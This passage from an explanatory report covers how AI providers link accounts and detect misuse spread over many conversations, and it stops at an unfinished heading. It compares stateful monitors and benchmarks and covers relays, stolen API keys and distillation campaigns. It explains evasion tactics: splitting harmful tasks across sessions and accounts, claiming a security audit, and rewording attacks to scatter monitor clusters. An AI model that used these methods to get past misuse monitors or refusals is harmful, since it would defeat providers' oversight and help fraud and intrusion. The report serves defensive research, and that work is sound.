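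One of the five tests looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. Pacheco and colleagues reasoned that an operator could use a model to reword every message but would probably keep the hashtags that reached the intended audience. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, the test flagged 1,809 accounts. Language models have since made rewording a bigger problem for detection. An AI provider could similarly look for what stays constant across reworded requests, such as the products, politicians or victims they mention.

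Other researchers have linked accounts through different kinds of behaviour. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a toolkit that finds accounts that retweet the same post, publish identical or similar text, share the same URL or reply to the same tweet. It also describes a method that counts a shared URL only if both accounts post it within a limited time, which should exclude many coincidences. Later work listed in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) includes graph neural networks, which learn patterns from the connections between accounts, and networks that combine several kinds of connection.

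Investigators still use the same kinds of evidence by hand. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced posts for X criticising American tariffs and technology policy. Another set of X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data. These accounts did not appear to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to connect the two sets through their behaviour on X.

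The accounts making the false claims repeatedly amplified accounts from the tariff campaign. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post, and all of them appeared to be fake, created in late 2025 and with few or no followers. This made the link much stronger, because if real people had also quoted the post, both sets might have come across it by chance.

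OpenAI was more cautious about another overlap, in which an account in the tariff campaign had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove that the two operations were connected. Images are easy to copy, so two operations with no staff in common can post the same one.

### Twenty-nine accounts and a shared playbook

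Two cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show how differently operations can spread their work over several accounts.

| | Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | MEK-aligned network (GTG-84006) |
|---|---|---|
| People | One | Several, at least four of them working for the movement's media outlets |
| Accounts | 29, used in rotation | Accounts with no shared infrastructure |
| What recurred | A script's requests for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts | The same playbook in every workspace, and a shared AI agent called Viktor |
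| What remains uncertain | Whether a political party was involved | Whether the movement's leaders controlled the work |

The Bangladeshi operator changed accounts to get around Anthropic's usage limits and avoid detection, but kept using the same script. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 invented stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is what 100 runs of the script would produce. Divided evenly, that is three or four runs per account, so no single account needed to stand out by its volume.

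The format of the requests was much more distinctive. Many people ask for 15 headlines, but few would repeatedly ask for that combination of headlines, stories and image prompts, in Bengali and about the same political parties. Anthropic lists the output format among the operation's identifying features but does not say how it first connected the accounts. The operator could change the numbers in the script within seconds, so a detector should not depend on those numbers alone.

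The other operation supported the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, an exiled opposition movement. Its members worked through a shared agent platform, where each workspace had long-term memory files containing banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and advice on avoiding detection. One member loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for others to reuse. In one case, the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts.

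Anthropic connected the users through the agent, the common playbook and their ties to the movement's media outlets, though it found no shared account infrastructure or visible coordination between them. A long, shared set of working instructions is good evidence of a link because two strangers are very unlikely to write the same one. Shared political language is weaker evidence. The network's output replaced the Iranian protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", but an independent MEK supporter might do the same.

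The evidence that people worked together was stronger than the evidence of who was in charge. The users mentioned an approval committee and repeatedly wrote "per our contract", which suggests an organised and possibly paid effort. Anthropic thought central direction was likely but could not verify it.

In both cases, the content of the work provided the most distinctive evidence. A provider that compared only cards and addresses could easily have missed the MEK network, and one that stored no prompts could not have compared the playbook. Exact matching can find a script that never changes, but software that groups conversations by meaning can also find requests whose wording varies.

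A provider sometimes needs to link one account to many identities elsewhere. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account run by a French advertising agency, because the sites shared hosting and a deployment identifier. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another, which also suggested coordination.

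### How links mislead

Some of the most obvious mistakes in linking accounts come from shared network addresses. Cao and colleagues found that most addresses used to log in to Facebook had fewer than 100 users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. Rarity weighting helps with the busiest addresses, such as those of universities and VPNs, but not with a small office whose twelve honest employees share an address that nobody else uses. Relays create a similar problem with payment, since one reseller's card may pay for accounts that serve many unrelated people.

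Popular tools and templates can make unrelated operations look connected. Two of the hacking groups in Anthropic's report used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which security testers can also download, but Anthropic found no connection between the groups. Anthropic also described two Iranian surveillance units that shared no staff or code but asked Claude to solve the same problems, because both had to use the same government case-management system.

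A signal can correctly link work to one operator without showing that all of it is misuse. In Kenya, one marketer used the same template to produce batches of 50 political posts disguised as spontaneous opinion and to write promotions for shops. The template correctly linked the two jobs, but a provider that treated the template itself as a sign of political manipulation would also flag ordinary advertising, including the work of any other marketer who had copied it.

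Genuine campaigns are hard to separate from fake ones because their members also coordinate. On one day in October 2018, the largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found contained 404 Twitter accounts that had posted through an app called Backfire Trump. The app sent messages to the US president about deaths from gun violence, apparently on behalf of people who had signed up. Pacheco and colleagues also warn that share buttons on news sites can make many unconnected readers post identical text.

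An AI provider would see similar links between accounts if a trade union asked its members to personalise a letter to their representatives with a chatbot. Thousands of accounts might submit the same rare template on the same evening. The accounts really would be connected, and more data about timing or wording would only strengthen the evidence of that. To distinguish the campaign from a deceptive operation, the provider would have to find out whether the accounts belonged to separate people who meant what they sent.

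A single misleading link in the graph can also merge unrelated groups. Suppose the scam office's 12 accounts form one group and an honest translation agency's 30 accounts form another. A worker in the office once freelanced for the agency and still uses its distinctive prompt template. If that template creates a strong link between the groups, the connected-components method merges them into one group of 42 accounts. If the provider then bans the whole group, only 29% of the banned accounts will belong to scammers.

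The structure of the merged group would reveal the problem, because only one of the 360 possible links between the office and the agency exists. A method that looks for groups with many links among their members would probably separate the two. An investigator can also remove the most doubtful link and see whether the group stays connected, or require two independent kinds of evidence for every link. Pacheco and colleagues proposed shuffling the features among accounts many times and keeping only links that are stronger than chance would produce.

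Investigators who split a group of linked accounts into smaller ones may miss that the same people are behind all of them. Pacheco and colleagues looked for Twitter accounts that had taken turns using the same usernames, and found one connected group of 722 accounts. An algorithm divided it into 13 denser subgroups, which the researchers suspected were different campaigns by the same people.

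## Detecting harm that is spread over many conversations

A provider that has linked twelve accounts knows which requests to read together, but it still has to work out whether they add up to something harmful. If the operators have divided the work well, no single conversation will reveal the harm. One approach is a stateful monitor, which uses information from earlier sessions or other accounts to assess a new request. Researchers published several designs for such monitors in 2026, along with evidence about where they fail.

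### Why the parts look harmless

Suppose somebody asks a model for a login page. An exchange classifier has to judge that request alone, and it could come from any of thousands of honest developers or from a fraudster building a fake banking site. Blocking the request would block all the developers too, while allowing it may give the fraudster one piece of the site. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the honest and fraudulent requests can be identical word for word.

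Harm is commonly spread over many conversations when people direct an operation, often because of how they work and not because they are trying to evade detection. The person running the operation keeps the plan in their head or in a spreadsheet and asks the model only for help with the next step. Workers in the invented scam office send isolated messages because they only need a translation at that moment.

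Other operators split their work deliberately. The group in Yemen that developed rocket guidance software spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. CyberScoop reports that the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign broke its work into separate tasks and told Claude it was conducting a legitimate security audit.

Sometimes the missing context is elsewhere in the same account. Anthropic found a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to request quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Each task seemed mundane on its own, but the same person also had Claude write a director briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

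An Iranian case that Anthropic calls GTG-30006 comes closest to a direct comparison of whole and divided requests. The operator used free Claude accounts in 16 single-user organisations (Anthropic's unit for grouping customers) to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator divided the projects into ordinary web-development tasks and continued them in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so it is unclear how much dividing it helped the operator.

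Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the effect of splitting harmful tasks under controlled conditions. They had experts divide two tasks, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into parts. They then gave the parts to nine models in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in a separate session for each part. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist.

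Over 1,080 runs, the success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% when the task was split within one conversation and 37.4% when it was split across separate sessions. Refusals also became less common as the parts were spread further apart. However, splitting made no meaningful difference with two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

The idea predates these experiments. Glukhov and colleagues gave a formal account of how individually permissible answers can combine into an impermissible one. Jones and colleagues showed that a weak model could keep the harmful plan and pass innocent-looking subtasks to a stronger, better-protected model. Chen and colleagues then built DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks split into parts and then checked by people, and found that mixing unrelated harmless requests among the parts made the harm harder to recognise. Their proposed monitor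 reads a conversation as it grows, which helps only if the operator keeps all the parts in one conversation.

### Grouping similar requests across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts. To test it, they built an attack in which a supervising model holds the plan and gives agents narrow tasks with no other context. The supervisor has the same role as the manager of a hybrid operation, and the provider of the agents' model never receives the instructions given to the supervisor.

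The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model. It solved none of ten hard security exercises by itself, but solved 37% to 40% when it could direct agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, typically flagged the agents only after they had taken at least twice as many actions as in earlier kinds of attack.

The stateful monitor handles each new request in five steps:

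1. A standard monitor gives the request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The monitor assigns the request to a cluster of similar requests from any account.
4. The cluster stores the suspicious conversations it has received, without duplicates and ranked by score.
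5. If the evidence is strong enough, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together and decides whether to allow the new request.

In the third step, the monitor compares the new request's embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, using the dot product, a standard measure of similarity. If the largest dot product is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the cluster with the largest dot product, and that cluster's centre shifts to reflect it. In the final version, the monitor can also draw evidence from several neighbouring clusters.

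A request reaches the final judge if its own score is high, but not high enough for immediate refusal, or if its cluster contains enough evidence from other sessions. The monitor counts the evidence as enough when the k highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold and at least k stored conversations pass a minimum score.

Suppose k is 3, the threshold for the sum is 1.5 and the minimum score is 0.4. A cluster holds conversations from three accounts with scores of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50, none high enough to justify a refusal. A fourth account then sends a closely related request that scores only 0.2. The three stored scores total 1.55, so the judge reviews the new request even though it looks harmless by itself. These values are invented, whereas Brown and colleagues set theirs using separate data.

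The clusters also make the monitor fast enough for live traffic. If a million stored conversations were grouped into 5,000 clusters, the monitor would make 5,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. It added negligible delay to about 99% of requests, because the judge read evidence for only a small fraction of them. Periodically regrouping all the stored conversations, as Anthropic's analysis tool Clio does, would be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

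### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in ordinary traffic taken from published collections of coding-agent and web conversations. One test had 10 ordinary conversations for every harmful one, and another had 100. They repeated the tests five times with fresh samples of ordinary traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

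| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks roughly 30% earlier. At a more sensitive setting with 100 times as much honest traffic, it took 25.4 harmful steps on the paper's timing measure, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor. The measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching each one sooner.

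Even a low false positive rate is a problem because honest conversations far outnumber harmful ones. In the larger test, 272 harmful conversations might be hidden among 27,200 honest ones. A false positive rate of 1.47% would then mean refusals in about 400 honest conversations, which is more than the total number of harmful ones. At the more sensitive setting, the rate was 4.30%, or about 1,170 honest conversations. A standard monitor would have to issue refusals in 9.01% of honest conversations to catch as many attacks, so memory helps. But both of the rates achieved with memory would be too high for automatic blocking at a provider where abuse is much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

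Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as honest traffic grows very large, but the table shows more clearly that both monitors become less effective. An example suggests why. Suppose an attack leaves six fragments in a cluster about repairing login pages, and one in 1,000 honest conversations also belongs there. With 2,720 honest conversations, about three fall in the cluster and the attack stands out. With 27,200, about 27 do. Some of these will look mildly suspicious, and because the monitor adds up only the highest scores, having more honest conversations in the cluster makes a high total more likely by chance. The provider has to raise the threshold to protect honest customers, and the six fragments may no longer reach it.

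The honest traffic was probably also easier to clear than a real provider's. It came mostly from ordinary software and web tasks, whereas professional security testers are the customers most likely to resemble attackers. According to the judge's instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work. However, both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably judge the same evidence better.

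Six people also spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and they produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They found that rewording an attack could scatter it over neighbouring clusters and delay a review, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems, but they say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

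The monitor in the exercise also unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. People who changed user IDs kept reusing variations of the same attempt, so the evidence built up in one place. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, but its flagging rate soon stopped rising as a single conversation grew longer. This is encouraging for detecting hybrid operations, whose workers often follow shared instructions. The person in Bangladesh who ran the same script from 29 accounts would have produced a similar pattern.

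### Counting what an account has obtained

The parts of a task do not always resemble one another, so a fake login page, an email and instructions for renting a server could easily end up in three different clusters. Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, instead looks for parts that would be useful together.

In Magnet, experts list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's output and records which components it contains as a binary vector, with a one for each component present and a zero for each one absent. Magnet combines a user's vectors with a logical OR, so the combined vector has a one wherever any session had a one. It flags the user when the combined vector contains at least k of the n components of any listed attack.

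An abstract attack with four components, A, B, C and D, shows how this works for one user.

| Session | Components in this session (A, B, C, D) | Combined vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 of 4 |

If k is 3, Magnet flags the user after the fifth session, although no session contained more than one component. It would not flag the user if k were 4. The harmless second session and the repeated request for A in the fourth do not change the total. An average suspicion score would have fallen after the second session, so a patient operator could lower it with ordinary work.

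Magnet ignores what users say they want. Isak and Dressman argue that anybody can claim to be a student or film-maker, whereas the model's output shows what the person received. They treat intention as a separate signal that a provider can add.

The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and their own attack runs. One detector judged each session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together.

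| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector was three percentage points of recall, or about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks. In another test, the researchers repeated the messages from one session to crowd out the rest. At 25 repetitions, the 20-message detector's recall had fallen from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. Between 5 and 15 repetitions, however, the simpler detector did about as well as Magnet or better. Repetition should not affect OR, so Magnet's losses probably came from the language model that marks the components, which may mark them inconsistently.

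Isak and Dressman assumed that the attacker used one user ID and did not adapt to the detector. An operation that spread its work over the 16 organisations in the Iranian case would have had 16 separate totals. The researchers suggest linking accounts by evidence that is harder to spread, such as payment details or devices, but did not test this. They studied only two kinds of harm. Magnet can detect an attack only if an expert has already listed its components.

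### What honest customers accumulate

Combining conversations with OR means that anything detected once counts permanently. This helps catch an attacker who works slowly, but it can also wrongly flag a long-term customer. In Isak and Dressman's example, a phishing attack requires a form that captures login details, an email template and hosting instructions. A freelance web developer could easily produce all three in a month for three different clients.

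This could quickly become a problem. Suppose an honest user has a 0.5% chance of obtaining each of four components in any session, and the components are independent. After m sessions, the chance of having obtained a particular component is 1 − 0.995^m.

| Sessions | Chance of holding a given component | Chance of holding at least three of four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | less than 0.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 17% |
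| 500 | 92% | 96% |

Raising k to 4 would cut the share of users flagged after 100 sessions to about 2%, but 71% would still be flagged after 500. The real chance of being flagged would vary greatly by occupation, because most people would never ask for some of the components, while a security tester might ask for all of them in a week.

The published test provides little evidence about this because it did not follow honest accounts through hundreds of sessions. Isak and Dressman did add harmless sessions to attack scenarios, and found that detection remained fairly stable. Even the false positive rate in their main test would be high for a real service. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about six of the other 168, or 3.6%. Among a million users of whom 100 were attackers, the same rates would produce 75 correct flags and about 36,000 wrong ones. The real false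 positive rate might be lower, because some of the non-attack scenarios were failed attacks rather than ordinary conversations.

A provider could stop counting components after a few months, although a slow operation might then escape detection. It could also require the components to concern the same target, such as a login page and an email that both imitate one bank. This would clear most web developers, but the provider would need a record of what each component was for, which a row of ones and zeros does not contain. The simplest precaution is to treat k of n as a reason to read the account's history, not to ban it.

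### What each design needs to know

The two monitors would make different mistakes.

| | Brown and colleagues | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Groups requests by | Similar content, from any account | User ID, whatever the content |
| Adds up | Suspicion scores | Components in the model's output |
| Works best when | Many accounts repeat related work | One account gathers dissimilar parts |
| Is likely to miss | Parts that do not resemble one another | Parts held in separate accounts, and attacks that no expert has listed |
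| Could wrongly flag | Customers whose work resembles an attacker's | Long-standing customers with varied work |

Brown and colleagues' monitor and Magnet also treat refused requests differently. In the Iranian case, the openly malicious requests that Claude refused were the most incriminating evidence. Brown and colleagues' monitor can store such a request and use it when assessing a milder one later. Magnet would usually record nothing, because a refusal gives the user no component.

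Neither design would easily detect the hypothetical scam office. Its translated love letters would fall into the same cluster as other users' love letters, and almost none would look suspicious. A version of Magnet might list four components of romance fraud: an invented persona, opening messages in bulk, coaching on how to reply, and a table of what each target has paid. Each worker's account would contain one or two of these. If the provider had already linked the twelve accounts, it could combine their vectors and find all four. But a wrong link would combine an honest customer's components with a stranger's, and larger groups of accounts would accumulate components faster.

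Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved that a provider cannot always tell from requests and account details whether separate accounts are pooling their answers. Suppose three accounts ask for A, B and C. They might belong to three strangers with separate projects, or one person might be collecting all three answers. If the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on them must treat the cases alike, so it either lets the attacker finish or blocks three honest people. More computing power would not help, because the provider's records don't show who reads the answers.

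Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked for the whole task. The tasks had 365 parts, and the researchers collected 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within those limits, none of the policies, including one adapted from Brown and colleagues' design, stopped attacks that requested the tasks part by part.

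This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' results. Their monitor worked because fragments of an attack resembled one another more than they resembled honest traffic. Sun and colleagues removed that difference by matching every fragment with honest requests for the same thing. Real traffic probably lies between the two, with many honest requests for login pages and far fewer for some specialised steps in a network intrusion.

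Sun and colleagues also found that the defender has an advantage when honest customers make sensitive requests through established, recognisable accounts and attackers use new ones. A monitor can then treat unfamiliar accounts more cautiously with little effect on other customers. This works only while a blocked operator cannot easily keep retrying. They conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, a real cost for each new identity or control over how people use the answers.

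### Flagging harm in time

A monitor can identify the right conversation and still flag it at the wrong moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this with about 6,200 artificial records of an AI agent at work. In some records, a user splits a harmful task into parts. Others contain prompt injections, in which malicious instructions reach the agent through a tool, for example in an email it reads. The rest are honest tasks and cases where the agent refuses.

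The researchers marked a "harm window" in each harmful record. It starts when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and ends when it carries out the final goal. In one record of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the window, because an earlier flag may interrupt work that is still innocent and a later one comes after the damage is done.

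They tested 17 monitor configurations. The table gives results on the divided tasks for four of them, all of which use the model Gemma 4. In the last two columns, each monitor can flag at most 10% of honest records.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful records flagged | First flag within the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The overall purpose of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
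| The agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model has picked out as relevant | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

All four monitors did well on the usual measures, but even the one with the best timing gave its first flag at the right moment in only half of the harmful records. Nearly all the mistakes were early flags, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The monitor that judged overall purpose had the highest AUC and the worst timing, partly because it tended to flag the user's message just before the agent acted on it. It also did little better than chance on prompt injections, with an AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.99 for the monitor that judged actions in context.

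How much an early flag matters depends on what the provider does with it. A warning before any harm occurs would help an investigator decide whether to read an account's history. An automatic system that stops the agent would interrupt a customer who has so far done nothing wrong, and allowing false flags on 10% of honest records is already generous.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the records in which the agent refused the first harmful request, depending on the model. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed, but the flags could still be useful in an account-level investigation. For example, OpenAI learned of the campaign against Japan's prime minister from a user who returned after a refusal.

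The benchmark has several weaknesses. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools' replies, and language models marked where the harm began. When two of them marked the same 40 records, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The researchers also used the test records to choose the threshold that gave the best timing. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Each record is judged separately, so a high score is not evidence that a monitor could connect several accounts.

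### What remains untested

These four studies relied on published conversations, laboratory attacks and artificial records, not on a provider's live traffic with its real accounts, payment records and proportion of abuse. A provider could run a stateful monitor for several months without letting it block anything, and have investigators check a random sample of its flags to estimate its precision.

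The studies also provide little evidence about slow work by groups of people. Brown and colleagues' attacks and most of the benchmark's records end when an agent completes a task, whereas a romance scam can last for months without a single step that completes it. The six people who tried to defeat Brown and colleagues' monitor were testers who could see its scores, which no scam worker would be able to do. Nobody has yet shown that either design can detect a scam office whose staff mostly translate messages.

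Operations that use several providers leave an even larger gap in detection, because a stateful monitor at one company can track only what that company received. Isak and Dressman note that an attacker could send each part of a task to whichever model was least likely to refuse it. They expect this to work better than using one model family, but did not test it. The dating-app network that Anthropic found had already divided its work between several companies' models. In the published cases, providers exchanged evidence after an investigator had found an operation, which is too late for a monitor that must assess each request as it arrives.

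## Resellers, API customers and the hidden end user

Most account-level signals depend on an account's history belonging to one person or organisation. But an API account may carry requests from thousands of people the provider has never dealt with.

Suppose a small company sells a translation app built on a model's API and sends all 5,000 users' requests through one account. Ten workers from the invented scam office use the app instead of subscribing to the model themselves. The provider sees one customer that translates contracts, homework and love letters around the clock. The provider has the company's payment card and network address, but not those of the app's users.

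This shared history can hide the workers or make the whole app look malicious, depending on how a monitor uses it. The ten workers are 0.2% of the app's 5,000 users, so they barely affect any average. But a monitor that counts the components of an attack, like Isak and Dressman's, could flag the whole app. Its users could reach 500 sessions in a morning, which was enough to get almost any honest customer flagged in the earlier example. If the provider then banned the account, it would cut off 4,990 honest people, and the ten workers could switch to another translation app.

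The table shows three ways in which one account can stand for several people.

| | Ordinary app | Relay | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | A developer with a real business | A reseller, often under a false name | An honest customer |
| People behind the requests | The app's users | The reseller's customers, who may be strangers to one another | The customer and the thief |
| Effect of banning the account | Honest users lose the app | The reseller moves its customers to another account | The victim loses service, and the thief looks for another key |

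### Stolen keys

An API key is a long password that a customer's software sends with every request. The provider bills the key's owner for every request sent with it, so anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Developers sometimes leave keys and passwords in the code of their apps. One French-speaking criminal that Anthropic investigated downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for such secrets.

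Anthropic suspects that this person was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment not to publish it. In several break-ins, the affiliates also took keys for AI models. They used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

Someone who steals an API key also gets the honest customer's history. The account is old, the payment card is real and the company exists, so scoring new accounts as riskier would make the thief look safer. The best clue is probably a sudden change in how the key is used, for example from answering customers' questions to scanning networks. That clue is much weaker if the victim runs an app with thousands of users, because their requests already vary from day to day.

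Cancelling a stolen API key stops the thief without closing the victim's account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks customers to revoke and replace any key they believe was exposed or misused, but they can do this only after they notice the problem.

### Relays and their pools of accounts

A relay sells access to a model through accounts it controls. Many of its customers live in countries where the provider does not offer its service. The studio behind the deceptive dating apps got access to Claude through a relay, but the best-documented customers of relays are AI companies.

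These companies wanted Claude's answers for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to copy a model's abilities without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so laboratories there typically reach it through relays, or "transfer stations".

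Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Relays spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The largest network in the report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

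An investigator who opened one of those accounts might have found a student's essay, a programmer's bug and a few questions from an AI laboratory. The laboratory's questions could also look innocent, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The campaigns stood out because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of accounts, and all concerned the same narrow skill.

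By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It linked the largest to Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with Claude, and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Most of the traffic came through two pools of fraudulent accounts. One pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other one.

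At the peak of the campaign, more than 3,500 accounts carried nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. That is roughly the number of steps in ten average coding-agent sessions in the data Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected, so one of these accounts might have passed for a busy developer's. Moonshot spread its traffic far more thinly, sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or fewer than six a day per account. Any per-account volume limit low enough to catch that would also catch most ordinary customers.

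Relays can also make money from their customers' conversations. According to Anthropic, many save these without the customers' knowledge and sell them to laboratories. It reports that SenseTime, one of the seven, bought such transcripts. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. The relay offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect training data.

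### Attributing traffic to an organisation

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a set of relay accounts instead of banning them one at a time. When a single account is banned, the relay loses only the cost of a replacement, much as merchants who sold Twitter accounts restocked within weeks of a purge. Knowing which accounts serve one laboratory lets Anthropic act against all of them together, including some that have sent almost no requests.

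In February, Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as coordinated, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

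Relays complicate this approach because they serve more than one customer. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators therefore have to attribute requests rather than accounts, since one account may carry requests from several campaigns and from unrelated users.

The reported size of a campaign depends on these judgements. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September count, for an overlapping period, was five times as high. Alibaba may have sent far more traffic in the summer, or Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba as the investigation continued. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because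 the evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

Anthropic has also tried to make the copied answers less useful. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which gives a competitor less to train on. This works no matter who holds the account or how many accounts there are, but it doesn't stop a relay's other customers, such as a scammer who wants a love letter translated and has no use for the reasoning.

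### People who did not know they were using Claude

Some of the people behind relay traffic had not chosen to use a relay. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi models to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. The 300,000 requests in ten days were of this kind. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek did much the same, looking for customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and passing some of their requests to Claude. Xiaomi, by contrast, apparently answered its customers with its own model and later replayed their conversations to Claude to produce training data.

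Anthropic could read what these users had typed, including material they probably would not have knowingly sent to an American company. One DeepSeek customer worked with data from a Russian defence ministry agency, and the forwarded requests contained working credentials for a government database. A Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Engineers in China used DeepSeek to build a case-management system for police.

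This means that several companies may separate a person from the provider. A developer in Europe might send a request to a routing service, which passes it to a Chinese laboratory, which passes it through a relay to Claude. Anthropic would see a fraudulent account, perhaps one that appears to be in Singapore or Japan, as most of Moonshot's did. Anthropic would be wrong to infer from the account's false registration that the developer is a fraudster. If the developer were running a scam, a ban would apply to the relay's account, and the developer would probably never hear of it.

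### How the companies and the Chinese government responded

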